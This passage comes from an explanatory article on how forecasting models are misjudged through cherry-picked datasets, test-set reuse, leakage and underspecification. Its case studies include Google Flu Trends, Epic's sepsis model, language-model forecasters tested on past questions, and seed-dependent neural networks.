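Two of the neural networks, Informer and TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset. Roque and colleagues found that an author could still present TCN as the best method with six well-chosen datasets, and Informer with five. Across all the datasets, exponential smoothing and a newer network called NHITS had the best median ranks, and exponential smoothing was the steadier of the two. Testing on six datasets instead of three reduced the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%.

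These figures show what authors could do, but not that they do it deliberately. Roque and colleagues also count an unlucky choice of datasets as cherry-picking. The effect on a reader is the same either way, and journals add another round of selection if they prefer papers in which the new method wins.

Unequal tuning has a similar effect. An author who tries 100 settings of a new network and one setting of each rival is comparing the best of 100 results with a single result. *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2025) compares leading architectures under a common procedure, using more than 3,500 networks trained on 14 datasets. No architecture was consistently ahead, and small changes to the experimental set-up or the error measure changed which one did best. Many published gains may therefore be smaller than the uncertainty in the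 comparison. A slightly lower benchmark error is a poor reason to prefer one architecture, even before considering robustness.

### Why image benchmarks have survived reuse

This suggests that researchers should have overfit the most popular benchmarks long ago, since thousands of papers report accuracy on the same ImageNet photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by collecting new test images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

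Recht and colleagues concluded that those drops came from slightly harder images in the new test sets, not from overfitting. If researchers had been exploiting quirks of the old test images, the better models' gains should have shrunk on the new ones, but they grew.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined 120 contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Contestants can submit many times, and after each submission they see their score on a public part of the test data. Their scores on a private part, which they see only at the end, decide the final ranking. If contestants had overfitted the public part, their private scores should have been clearly worse than their public scores. The paper found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

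Reusing the test set could, in principle, have done far more damage. Suppose a contestant submits 1,000 sets of random guesses to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions, reverses every set that scores below 50%, and then submits the majority vote. The vote will score about 60% on those questions but only 50% on new ones. Using feedback this way inflates the score much more than picking the best of the 1,000 random sets, which would score only about 51.6%. The results from Kaggle suggest that contestants mostly use feedback to find better models and rarely exploit it in this way.

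The size of the test sets also helps. Researchers reuse 50,000 ImageNet photographs, which are close to independent. For a classifier that is right 75% of the time, measured accuracy on that many photographs has a standard deviation of only 0.19 percentage points, so the best of 1,000 equally good, independent classifiers would look about 0.6 points more accurate than it is. A year of hourly demand, if it changes as slowly as in the earlier example, is equivalent to only about 179 independent cases. The best of 1,000 forecasters would then look better than it is by about a quarter of the loss's standard deviation, about 17 times the bias with 50,000 independent cases.

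Recht's experiment also has no equivalent in forecasting, because nobody can draw a second sample of the winter of 2022 the way a team can photograph more dogs. New data for a forecaster always come from a later period, when the process may have changed, so a disappointing result can reflect overfitting to the validation period, distribution shift or both. The image studies are good evidence that reusing a large, varied test set is fairly safe, but they provide little evidence that it is safe to compare hundreds of forecasters on one winter.

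### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in November 2008, is often cited as an example of overfitting by selection. It used Google searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits in the current week that were for flu-like illness. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes that share after a delay of one to two weeks, whereas Google could count searches after about a day.

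Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues describe how they built Google Flu Trends in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009). They started with the 50 million most common US search queries and 128 weeks of CDC flu data from 2003 to 2007 for each of nine regions. For every query in every region, they fitted a one-variable model on 96 of the weeks, measured its correlation with the CDC data on the other 32, and repeated this until each week had been held out once. They ranked the queries by their average score across the regions, then tried combining different numbers of the top-scoring queries. The top 45 gave the best held-out fit.

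The final model was very simple:

ln(I/(1 − I)) = α · ln(Q/(1 − Q)) + ε

Here, I is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, Q is the share of all searches that used one of the 45 queries, α is the fitted coefficient and ε is the error. A model this small can hardly memorise its training data. Nearly all of the fitting happened in the choice of queries.

Useless queries could have matched the flu data well by chance. If the 128 weeks in one region were independent, the best of 50 million unrelated series would be expected to have a correlation of about 0.46. But flu and many searches rise and fall smoothly each winter, so the weeks are not independent. If they were equivalent to only a dozen independent weeks, the best correlation would exceed 0.9. Requiring a good fit in nine regions helps less than it seems to, because winter comes to all of them at about the same time.

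The query ranking showed signs of overfitting to the validation set. All 45 chosen queries were related to flu, but 19 of the next 55 were not, including searches about high school basketball, whose season coincides with flu season. Adding the 81st query, "oscar nominations", sharply reduced accuracy.

Ginsberg and colleagues tested their model on 42 weeks from 2007 and 2008 that they had not used in any earlier step. Its average correlation with the CDC data was 0.97 on those weeks and 0.90 on the weeks used for fitting. The 0.97 is therefore free of selection bias, but the test weeks cover a single ordinary flu season, which the nine regions largely shared.

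A new strain of flu, H1N1, reached the United States in spring 2009. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and CDC staff, reported a correlation of 0.29 between the model's estimates and the CDC data for the first wave, from March to August, excluding two weeks of intense media attention. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) found that the model's estimate of illness above the normal seasonal level was only 3% of the excess in the CDC data.

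Olson and colleagues also report an R² of 0.91 for the early wave, which seems to conflict with the correlation of 0.29, but the two analyses treat the period differently. The high R² is compatible with the huge underestimate because correlation and R² measure whether two lines move together after rescaling. A model that rises at the right time, but by a tiny fraction of the right amount, can therefore score well. Google's developers had used correlation to select and validate their queries.

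The choice of queries explains much of the miss. According to Cook and colleagues, searches about complications of flu, such as pneumonia and bronchitis, made up 48% of the original model's search volume, while queries containing the word "flu" made up only 2%. In 2009, people searched for complications less than the number of flu cases would have predicted, but searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to track the CDC data closely. Both kinds of query had risen and fallen with flu in the winters of 2003 to 2007, so selecting queries by how well they matched flu in those winters could not show which would keep working in a summer pandemic.

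Google replaced the model in September 2009 with one that used about 160 queries, most of them containing "flu". The new model's correlation was 0.95 for the first wave, which was in its training data, and 0.99 for the second, which came mostly after that data ended.

The new model later failed in the opposite direction. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that the model's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Olson and colleagues report that in the winter of 2012–13 it estimated a national peak of 10.6% of doctor visits, when the CDC figure was 6.1%, and that the estimated peak came three weeks late. The R² for that season was still 0.90.

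Lazer and colleagues built a simple model from the CDC's delayed reports and the time of year. It was more accurate than Google Flu Trends, with a mean absolute error of 0.311 percentage points compared with 0.486. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232, so the searches did contain useful information.

Lazer and colleagues blamed the search through 50 million queries to fit 1,152 data points, which they thought had made the original model "part flu detector, part winter detector". They write that the developers had to weed out seasonal queries such as those about basketball, though in Ginsberg's account the automatic cut-off at 45 excluded them. They also blamed changes to Google's search engine. In 2011 Google began suggesting search terms, and in early 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could have increased flu-related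 searches without any increase in flu. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the model's errors.

This evidence is circumstantial, since Google never published the full list of queries. The usual explanation at the time was that alarming news coverage made healthy people search for flu. Ginsberg and colleagues had warned of this risk in their original paper. Lazer and colleagues accept that news coverage may have contributed in 2012–13, but point out that it cannot explain two years of overestimates.

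Several groups showed that regular correction would have prevented the worst errors of Google Flu Trends. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* (2014) kept refitting the relation between searches and flu as new CDC data arrived. Adding Google's estimates to a model based on past flu levels then reduced its error on new weeks by 16% to 53%, depending on how much recent history the model used. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* combined past flu levels with only the search data that Google made public, and outperformed the last version of Google Flu Trends.

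Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, corrected each estimate using the CDC data and Google's estimates from the previous three weeks. This reduced the mean squared error by 44% over five seasons and by 80% in 2012–13. The corrected estimates were also more accurate than the CDC's own preliminary figures. Google had already stopped publishing its estimates in 2015, according to *Social media* (2021), a review of disease surveillance methods.

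None of these studies separates the error due to overfitting from the error due to changed behaviour, but the pattern of the misses suggests that the 2009 failure was partly a result of selection. The developers chose queries using only a few winters of data, and many of those queries followed winter illness in general. The relation still held in 2007–08, a season not used for selection, so the failure was not overfitting in the strict sense. The relation broke only when flu arrived at a different time of year and people searched differently.

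The overestimates of 2011 to 2013 look even less like overfitting. Queries that had matched the training data by luck would tend to lose their correlation with flu in later seasons, but the updated model kept most of its correlation. Its estimates were consistently too high and could be corrected with recent data, which would be expected if people had started to make more flu-related searches for the same amount of flu. Changed search behaviour therefore explains most of the later error better than overfitting does. Adding other ordinary winters from before 2009 to the test set would probably not have revealed either failure.

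## Leakage: when the test data is not really unseen

Held-out data can reveal overfitting only if it is really held out. Leakage occurs when information that would not be available in real use reaches a model or its developers during testing, which makes the test error too low. A simpler or better regularised model would overfit less and do better on new data, but leakage is a fault in the test rather than the model. Even a perfectly regularised model would get the same misleadingly low error, because using the leaked information is the best way to predict the test cases.

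### Splitting at random and splitting by date

Suppose the level of a region's electricity demand follows a random walk whose independent daily changes have a variance of 1 squared gigawatt. A developer randomly assigns 80% of the days to the training set and the rest to the test set, then fits a flexible model whose only input is the date. If the nearest training days are a days before and b days after a test day, the best possible estimate interpolates between them and has an expected squared error of ab/(a + b). This error is 0.5 when both adjacent days are in the training set, and it averages about 0.58 over the whole test set.

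In real use, there are no later days to interpolate from. The best forecast for h days ahead is the latest known level, with an expected squared error of h, which averages 15.5 over the following month, about 27 times the test error. The test error was so much lower because the random split measured how well the model fills gaps, which is much easier than forecasting. The model did not overfit, since the example contains no noise to memorise and no other estimate would do better on the test days. The process did not change between testing and use.

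The size of the effect varies widely across real datasets. The R² of the retail sales regression described earlier fell by more than half under a split by date. Some of that fall may have come from testing on different months, because R² compares a model's errors with the spread of outcomes in the test set. Stanford MSE 125's *Backtesting and Time Series Validation* makes the same comparison for daily air quality in Los Angeles and finds hardly any difference. Its model is a linear regression on the previous day's air quality index, the averages of the past three and seven days, and the day of the year.

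| | R² | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, random split of 2021–2024 | 0.664 | 15.4 |
| Regression, trained on 2021–2022 and tested on 2023 | 0.686 | 16.4 |
| "Same as yesterday", tested on 2023 | 0.662 | 16.1 |

The split by date gives a slightly better R² and a slightly worse absolute error than the random split, and the two use different test days, so the comparison shows no clear inflation. The previous day's value for a test day was probably in the training set, which the course notes count as leakage. But a forecaster in real use would also know yesterday's value, so this input gives the model no unfair advantage. A regression with five coefficients, fitted to more than 1,000 days, can also memorise little about particular days. A random split inflates the score more when the model is flexible enough to learn the local level around each date, as in the random-walk example.

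The split by date is still the right test, and here it shows that the regression had a slightly larger absolute error than a forecast that repeats yesterday's value. The random split did not reveal this because nobody had run the simple forecast on it.

### Later data in the inputs

Splitting the data by date does not prevent leakage if the inputs still contain later information. Developers often scale each series by dividing it by its maximum. If they take the maximum over the whole history, including the test years, every series reaches 1 at some point. A series that has not risen above 0.6 by the end of the training period must therefore reach 1 during the test period. A model trained on many regions can learn this rule and forecast the test years well, but the rule is useless in practice because nobody knows a series' future maximum. Calculating the maximum from the training years alone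 removes this leak.

Choosing inputs can leak test data in the same way. Suppose a developer compares 10,000 unrelated series with 100 independent days of demand, keeps the one with the highest correlation, and only then sets aside the last 50 days for testing. By chance, the chosen series will correlate with demand at nearly 0.4, and on average the correlation will be as strong in the test days as in the training days. An untouched test set would correct for selection on validation data, but this developer used all 100 days to choose the series.

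Some inputs are available only after the outcome. Many developers have records of past temperatures, for example, but a grid operator forecasting tomorrow's demand has only a temperature forecast. Suppose a model's expected squared error is 1 squared gigawatt with recorded temperatures, and each degree changes demand by 1 gigawatt. If the temperature forecasts have an independent error with a variance of 4 squared degrees, the model's expected squared error in use will be 5 squared gigawatts.

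Databases can also replace old figures with corrected ones. The energy company Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) notes that many databases no longer hold the original values. A trading model tested on those years would have access to figures that no investor had seen at the time.

### How common leakage is in published research

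*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collected 20 reviews of errors in research that uses machine learning. The reviews covered 17 fields and found errors in 329 papers. Every review reported some form of leakage. Three reviews found problems in every paper they examined: 17 papers in satellite imaging, 62 in radiology and 30 in computer security.

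Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage. Four match the examples above: preparing the training and test data together, using both sets to choose inputs, training on data later than the test data, and using inputs that would not be available in practice. An example of the last is a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. The other four types are having no test set, duplicate records in both sets, related cases in both sets (such as two samples from one patient), and a test set that does not represent the cases the claim is about.

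This definition is broad. It includes having no test set, which is really unchecked overfitting, and having an unrepresentative one, which is closer to distribution shift. But Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the total of 329 papers may be too low, because most of the reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

Researchers checked the code of 12 papers for leakage. Of the 124 papers they considered, these were the only ones that predicted civil war, tested the model on separate data and shared all their data and code. Four of the 12 claimed that complex models, such as random forests, were much better than logistic regression, a statistical method that is decades old. All four had leakage, and none of the other eight had errors of this kind.

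In one of the four, the researchers filled in missing values in the training and test data together, so information could pass between the two sets. Two others reused a dataset filled in this way. The fourth used inputs that were stand-ins for civil war itself, which gave it nearly perfect accuracy. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three cases. In the remaining case, their advantage in AUROC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

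The 12 papers are a small sample, and researchers who share their code may be more careful than most. The pattern is still informative because the papers with the most impressive results were the ones with faulty tests, so ranking the methods by published accuracy would have put the leaky ones first.

Kapoor and Narayanan found that nobody could have spotted these errors by reading the papers. They propose that researchers publish a form that explains why their test data is separate from their training data, why each input is legitimate, and why the test cases represent the ones they want to predict. They argue that the form would have exposed the leakage in all four papers. However, reviewers can verify the answers only if they also have the data and code.

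### Test series in the pretraining data

Time-series foundation models are especially prone to leakage because researchers test them on public datasets, which may include series from the pretraining data. A model that memorised a series during pretraining can appear to be forecasting unseen data.

Removing exact copies of the test data does not fully prevent leakage. Suppose a model has learned French electricity demand through the winter of 2022–23, when demand fell sharply, and a researcher tests it on a neighbouring country's demand for the same winter, a series that was not in the pretraining data. If the two countries' departures from normal demand have a correlation of 0.9, recalling the French figures could account for 81% of the variance in the neighbour's departures.

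*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that repeated samples and correlated series from overlapping periods can both make results overly optimistic. It also reports that no large-scale audit has checked claims that foundation models can forecast standard public datasets without having trained on them. The size of the effect is therefore unknown. A low error on an old public dataset is weaker evidence for a foundation model than for a model where the tester knows all of the training data. Testing on data recorded after the model's release would avoid both kinds of overlap.

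### Language models tested on past questions

Researchers also use large language models to forecast world events, such as elections and wars, usually by asking for the probability that something will happen by a certain date. The cleanest test is to ask about the future and wait, but that can take months or years. Many researchers therefore ask about events that have already happened and try to limit the model to information from before the outcome. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways the answer can still reach the model.

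The simplest route for leakage is through the training data. Researchers often rely on a developer's stated knowledge cutoff, but developers publish these dates to tell users when answers may be out of date, not to guarantee that the model has seen no later data. Some cutoffs may cover only pretraining and not the data that developers add afterwards. Paleka and colleagues tested a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they asked it when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, it reported no meeting. When they first told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered that the two had met in San Francisco on 15 November. This suggests leakage but doesn't prove it, because newspapers had already discussed a possible November meeting in October, and the model might have guessed the date.

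Leakage can also come through web search. Many forecasting systems use it, and researchers restrict the results to pages published before the supposed forecast date. But publishers update pages without changing the date, and old articles can appear beside new headlines. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese group of atomic bomb survivors, with results limited to January to September 2024. One result, dated January, mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee did not announce until October.

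Even correctly dated pages can leak information, because a modern search engine ranks old pages using what people later found important. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently returned results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. A model given those results before forecasting 2020 would have a hint that the institute mattered. A comparable search for "June 18", the date of the Battle of Waterloo, showed no such bias. These are single examples, and Paleka and colleagues describe some of them as strong suspicions rather than proof.

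The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a researcher could include the question in a 2025 test only because the answer was already no. A model given the date of the test could infer this without any information about her health. Conversely, if a question asks whether something will happen before a distant deadline, only a yes can settle it early, so its presence in a test made before the deadline reveals that the answer is yes.

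Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one benchmark, and at least 10% in another, revealed the answer in this way. Researchers often score such forecasts by the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). If a model averages 0.20 on ordinary questions and gets the leaked ones exactly right, leaks in 3.8% of questions would improve its overall score to about 0.192, and leaks in 10% would improve it to 0.18. Improvements of this size could change which of two similar models scores better, though they would not make a poor forecaster look good.

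Questions generated from news reports have a more serious problem, because newspapers report events that happened and rarely mention those that did not. One benchmark asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, a question nobody would ask in advance unless they suspected the answer.

To measure how much such clues could help a model, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model released in 2021, on earlier questions from that benchmark and tested it on later ones. It had no news articles and could not have known the outcomes, yet it answered up to 80% of the four-option questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. It scored only 55% and 59% on questions from the human forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, so the clues were mainly in the wording of the generated questions.

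Training a language model on past questions adds another leak. If the model is first trained on who won an election and then has to predict who will win the earlier primaries, it can infer the second answer from the first. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but the model has then always been trained on events up to just before each question, so it learns to forecast only a short way ahead.

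Paleka and colleagues argue that a test with these flaws cannot distinguish forecasting from recall and guesswork. They do not show that leakage explains any published model's score, and they note that some of these problems may leave the ranking of models unchanged. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. They also recommend searching archives with reliable dates, and asking about events after the model's release, or at least a few months after its stated cutoff. This last remedy leaves fewer questions, from a shorter period, because developers have been moving cutoffs closer to release dates.

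Later work has proposed stricter controls. *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in finance, recommends a separate text collection for each test period, with a strict publication cutoff and a gap between the training and validation data. It also suggests requiring the model to justify each forecast with evidence published before the decision. That would make a forecast easier to check, but a model could still base the forecast on an outcome in its training data and cite older evidence that fits it.

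*Reading or Remembering?* (2026) tests whether language models that read central bank statements infer where inflation is heading or remember what happened next. One method is to give a model only a date and ask about an outcome it could know only from later text. Another is to compare versions of the same model trained on text up to different known dates. If a version does better on outcomes before its cutoff than on those after it, memory is a likely reason. Comparing versions is better than comparing a model with random guessing, since a model may guess well without having seen the outcome. But economic data are sparse, and the researchers found too few varied outcomes within a single year to tell whether a model remembered individual quarters.

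### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of hospital record software, released a model in 2018 that gives each hospital patient a sepsis risk score several times an hour. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert for 18% of all stays.

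One of the researchers, Karandeep Singh, explained the difference in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic's developers identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model can score well under that definition by predicting when clinicians will act, even if it tells them nothing new. Singh thought Epic's definition of sepsis was not the one that mattered to patients, though he did not think its analysis was wrong.

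Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, looked more closely at whether the model relied on clinicians' suspicions. They calculated the AUROC three times on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, each time using scores from a shorter part of the stay. They also built a simple baseline model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any of the clinicians' orders.

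| Scores used | Epic model | Baseline model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | not reported |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The 0.87 includes scores from after patients had developed sepsis, so it is weak evidence of how well the model predicts sepsis. The drop from 0.62 to 0.47 is harder to interpret. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids or tests for sepsis before the patient met the formal criteria. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, said in a news release quoted by Becker's Hospital Review that she and her colleagues suspected some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis".

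But the baseline model, which had no data on orders, also lost 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. Much of the drop therefore probably reflects the difficulty of predicting sepsis earlier, with less data. The scoring method may have contributed too. Kamran and colleagues represented each stay by its highest score, and half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within about five hours of admission, which left few earlier scores to choose from. The evidence for leakage is that Epic's model lost 0.06 more than the baseline and had antibiotics among its inputs. An Epic spokesperson replied that other organisations had found the model improved patient outcomes when used with different clinical routines.

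Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, close to Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The first version's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same visits. When the researchers used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics or a relevant test, the new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90, so it did not depend much on information from those orders.

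Clinicians' judgement also affects this test through the definition of sepsis, which required both a culture (a laboratory test for infection) and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected therefore counted as not having it. Clinicians also saw the new model's alerts, which may have led them to order the cultures and antibiotics that made a patient count as a case. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge both problems but found no change in the rate of sepsis after the new model came into use.

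In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version while it ran silently in three hospitals near Boston, to avoid the influence of alerts. They first used a common method that takes one score per stay. For patients who developed sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it was the highest score of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86. They then took a score every hour, starting two hours after admission, and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The average AUROC fell to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for every true one rose from 6 to 24.

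The common method leaks information through the scoring rather than through the model. It selects the eight hours before onset, which requires knowing when onset will occur, and a doctor looking at an alert doesn't know that. The method also ignores false alarms that the same patients set off earlier.

The second version may still be better than the first, despite the 0.62. Tuttle and colleagues tested it without adjusting it to their hospitals. They also calculated the AUROC separately for each hour since admission, so giving higher scores in the first hours, when sepsis is most common, could not raise the result. Wong, Currey and colleagues also evaluated individual scores, but they used locally adjusted models and a 12-hour horizon, and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85. Even then, clinicians would have had to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours.

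### How leakage hides a failure to extrapolate

Forecasting requires extrapolating from what is known now to what happens later. A leaky test measures performance on an easier task, such as filling gaps between known days or recognising an illness that doctors are already treating. A model can excel at such tasks without being able to forecast.

Leakage can also make developers choose the wrong model. Suppose a second model of the drifting electricity demand uses the number of households connected to the grid, which the operator knows a month ahead, instead of the date. Its expected squared error is 4 on any day. In the random split, the date-only model looks far better, with an error of 0.58. Over the following month, the date-only model's error averages 15.5, so the second model is the better choice. Selecting the model with the lowest test error therefore favours the one that gains most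 from the leak, although that gain disappears when the model forecasts new days.

Leakage produces low error before deployment and high error afterwards even when the data have not shifted, so developers may mistake it for distribution shift. Kamran and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.47 for the same model in the same hospital over the same period. Developers who make this mistake may retrain the model on newer data and repeat the faulty test. They can check for leakage by rerunning the original test with only the information available at the time of each forecast. If the error on the old data rises to the level seen in use, leakage is the more likely explanation.

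## Forecasters that agree on the validation set and disagree elsewhere

Underspecification occurs when many different models reach the same validation error. That error is accurate for each model on new data of the same kind, whereas overfitting and leakage make validation error lower than the error in use. But the models can behave very differently under other conditions, and a developer who compares only their validation errors has no basis for choosing one that will still forecast well.

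### Two drivers that move together

Suppose an electricity price depends on two drivers, m₁ and m₂, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1:

y = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + ε

Here ε is unpredictable noise. If a model's weights are wrong by a and b, its forecast is off by am₁ + bm₂, besides the noise. When the drivers have a correlation of r, this adds

a² + b² + 2rab

to the expected squared error. Xue (2026), in *Falsifiable Compositional Reasoning in Time Series Forecasting*, uses this formula to explain why past data can fail to expose a faulty forecaster.

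Let a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, so the model gives too much weight to one driver and too little to the other. In the historical data, where r = 0.98, the added error is only 0.01 because the drivers rise and fall together and the two mistakes nearly cancel. If the correlation changes to −0.75, the same mistakes add 0.875, nearly ninety times as much, even though each driver still varies over its usual range.

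If the noise has a variance of 1, the correct model's expected squared error is 1 and the flawed model's is 1.01. In an earlier example, a year of hourly demand was equivalent to about 179 independent cases. With that much validation data, and normally distributed drivers and noise, the flawed model would have the lower validation error about a quarter of the time. The expected gap would reach two standard errors at about 1,600 independent cases.

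D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found a similar weakness in linear scores that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Researchers group highly correlated variants into clusters and keep one from each. The team built 1,000 scores that differed in which variants they kept. The scores had similar errors on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database, but their errors varied far more on non-British participants. The rank correlation between the two sets of errors was only 0.135, where 1 would mean that the scores' errors ranked in the same order in both groups.

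### Early epidemic curves

Underspecification does not require many parameters. A standard model of an epidemic has two. In a population of N people, of whom S can still catch the disease and I are infectious, the number of infectious people changes at the rate

dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D

where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone can still catch it, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D. The early case counts reveal this difference but not β or D separately.

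For example, a transmission rate of β = 0.3 a day with an infectious period of D = 10 days and a rate of β = 0.7 a day with D = 2 days both give an early growth rate of 0.2 a day, which doubles infections about every three and a half days. But the share of the population infectious at the peak is 30% with the longer infectious period and 4.5% with the shorter one. This share is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD is the number of people each early case infects.

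D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model to early data simulated from the model itself, so its form was exactly right. The forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure happened to start. Two of the fitted models matched the early data equally well but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. Holding out some of the early weeks would not have helped, since both models would have fitted those too.

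Later case counts separate the curves only once enough people have caught the disease to slow its spread, and by then a forecast of the peak is much less useful. Epidemiologists therefore also use studies of how long patients carry the virus to narrow the range of D, and data on how often people meet to narrow the range of β.

### Networks that differ only in their random seed

A neural network usually starts with random weights and trains on data in a random order, both determined by a number called the seed. D'Amour's team trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet that differed only in their seeds. The copies' accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of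 its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

The team also trained 15 versions of a forecaster that predicts from hospital records whether a patient will develop acute kidney injury within 48 hours. They used five seeds for each of three network designs, and all 15 versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a scale where 100 is perfect. They then changed the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The timing and choice of tests partly reflect hospital routine, because doctors order extra tests at unusual hours for patients who worry them.

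The changes lowered the scores and spread them further apart. Two versions that differed only in their seeds each reversed many decisions, mostly for different patients or at different times. The experiment shows that equally accurate versions relied on hospital routine to different degrees. It does not show how the forecaster would perform in another hospital, because the altered records were artificial and the time of a test also carries some real medical information.

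Later work has clarified how much seeds matter. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 copies of a small network on CIFAR-10. The best and worst copies differed by 1.4 percentage points on the test set, but nearly all of that difference was luck. Copies that ranked in the top quarter on one half of the test images beat the average by only 0.02 points on the other half.

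Jordan also trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated how much their true accuracy varied, excluding noise from the limited size of the test set. The standard deviation was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of objects. The networks were thus almost equally accurate on familiar data, as D'Amour's team had argued, but their accuracy varied more than seven times as much on unfamiliar data.

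Seeds still account for only a small part of the fragility in these experiments. Pixelation lowered the average network's accuracy by 56 points, while the standard deviation between copies was 2.4 points. Most of the loss was common to all the copies, so picking the right seed would have recovered little of it. Changing only the seed is a very small change, and networks with different designs or inputs may differ more.

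### Forecasters with nearly equal errors

More recent studies have looked for the same effect in forecasting. In *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity*, Albini, Mishra and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 19 architectures on 11 datasets and kept every model whose validation error was within 5% of the best. On one day of Spanish electricity prices, 98 of the 208 models kept predicted a higher price 24 hours later and 110 predicted a lower one. For electricity demand in Queensland, 165 of 332 models predicted that the next peak would come in the evening and 167 predicted the following morning. Models that a developer would regard as equally good would therefore lead an operator to opposite decisions about when to discharge a battery.

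The researchers picked these cases as illustrations. Averaged over all the datasets, about 20% of the models disagreed with the majority on whether the next step would be up or down. Disagreement about direction can also exaggerate the difference between models when the expected change is small, since forecasts of +0.1 and −0.1 are close together.

Good forecasters can differ only to a limited extent under familiar conditions. If two forecasters both have an expected squared error within δ of the best attainable, their forecasts differ by at most 2√δ in root mean square. With a noise variance of 1 and δ = 0.01, that is 0.2, or a fifth of the typical error. No such limit applies after a shift, as the two drivers show.

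Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, measured this disagreement in forecasts of how much US share prices would fluctuate. They trained pairs of networks from identical starting weights, on identical data in the same order, and changed only the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. The forecasts in a pair typically differed by 5% to 17% of the usual forecast error, while the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7% of it.

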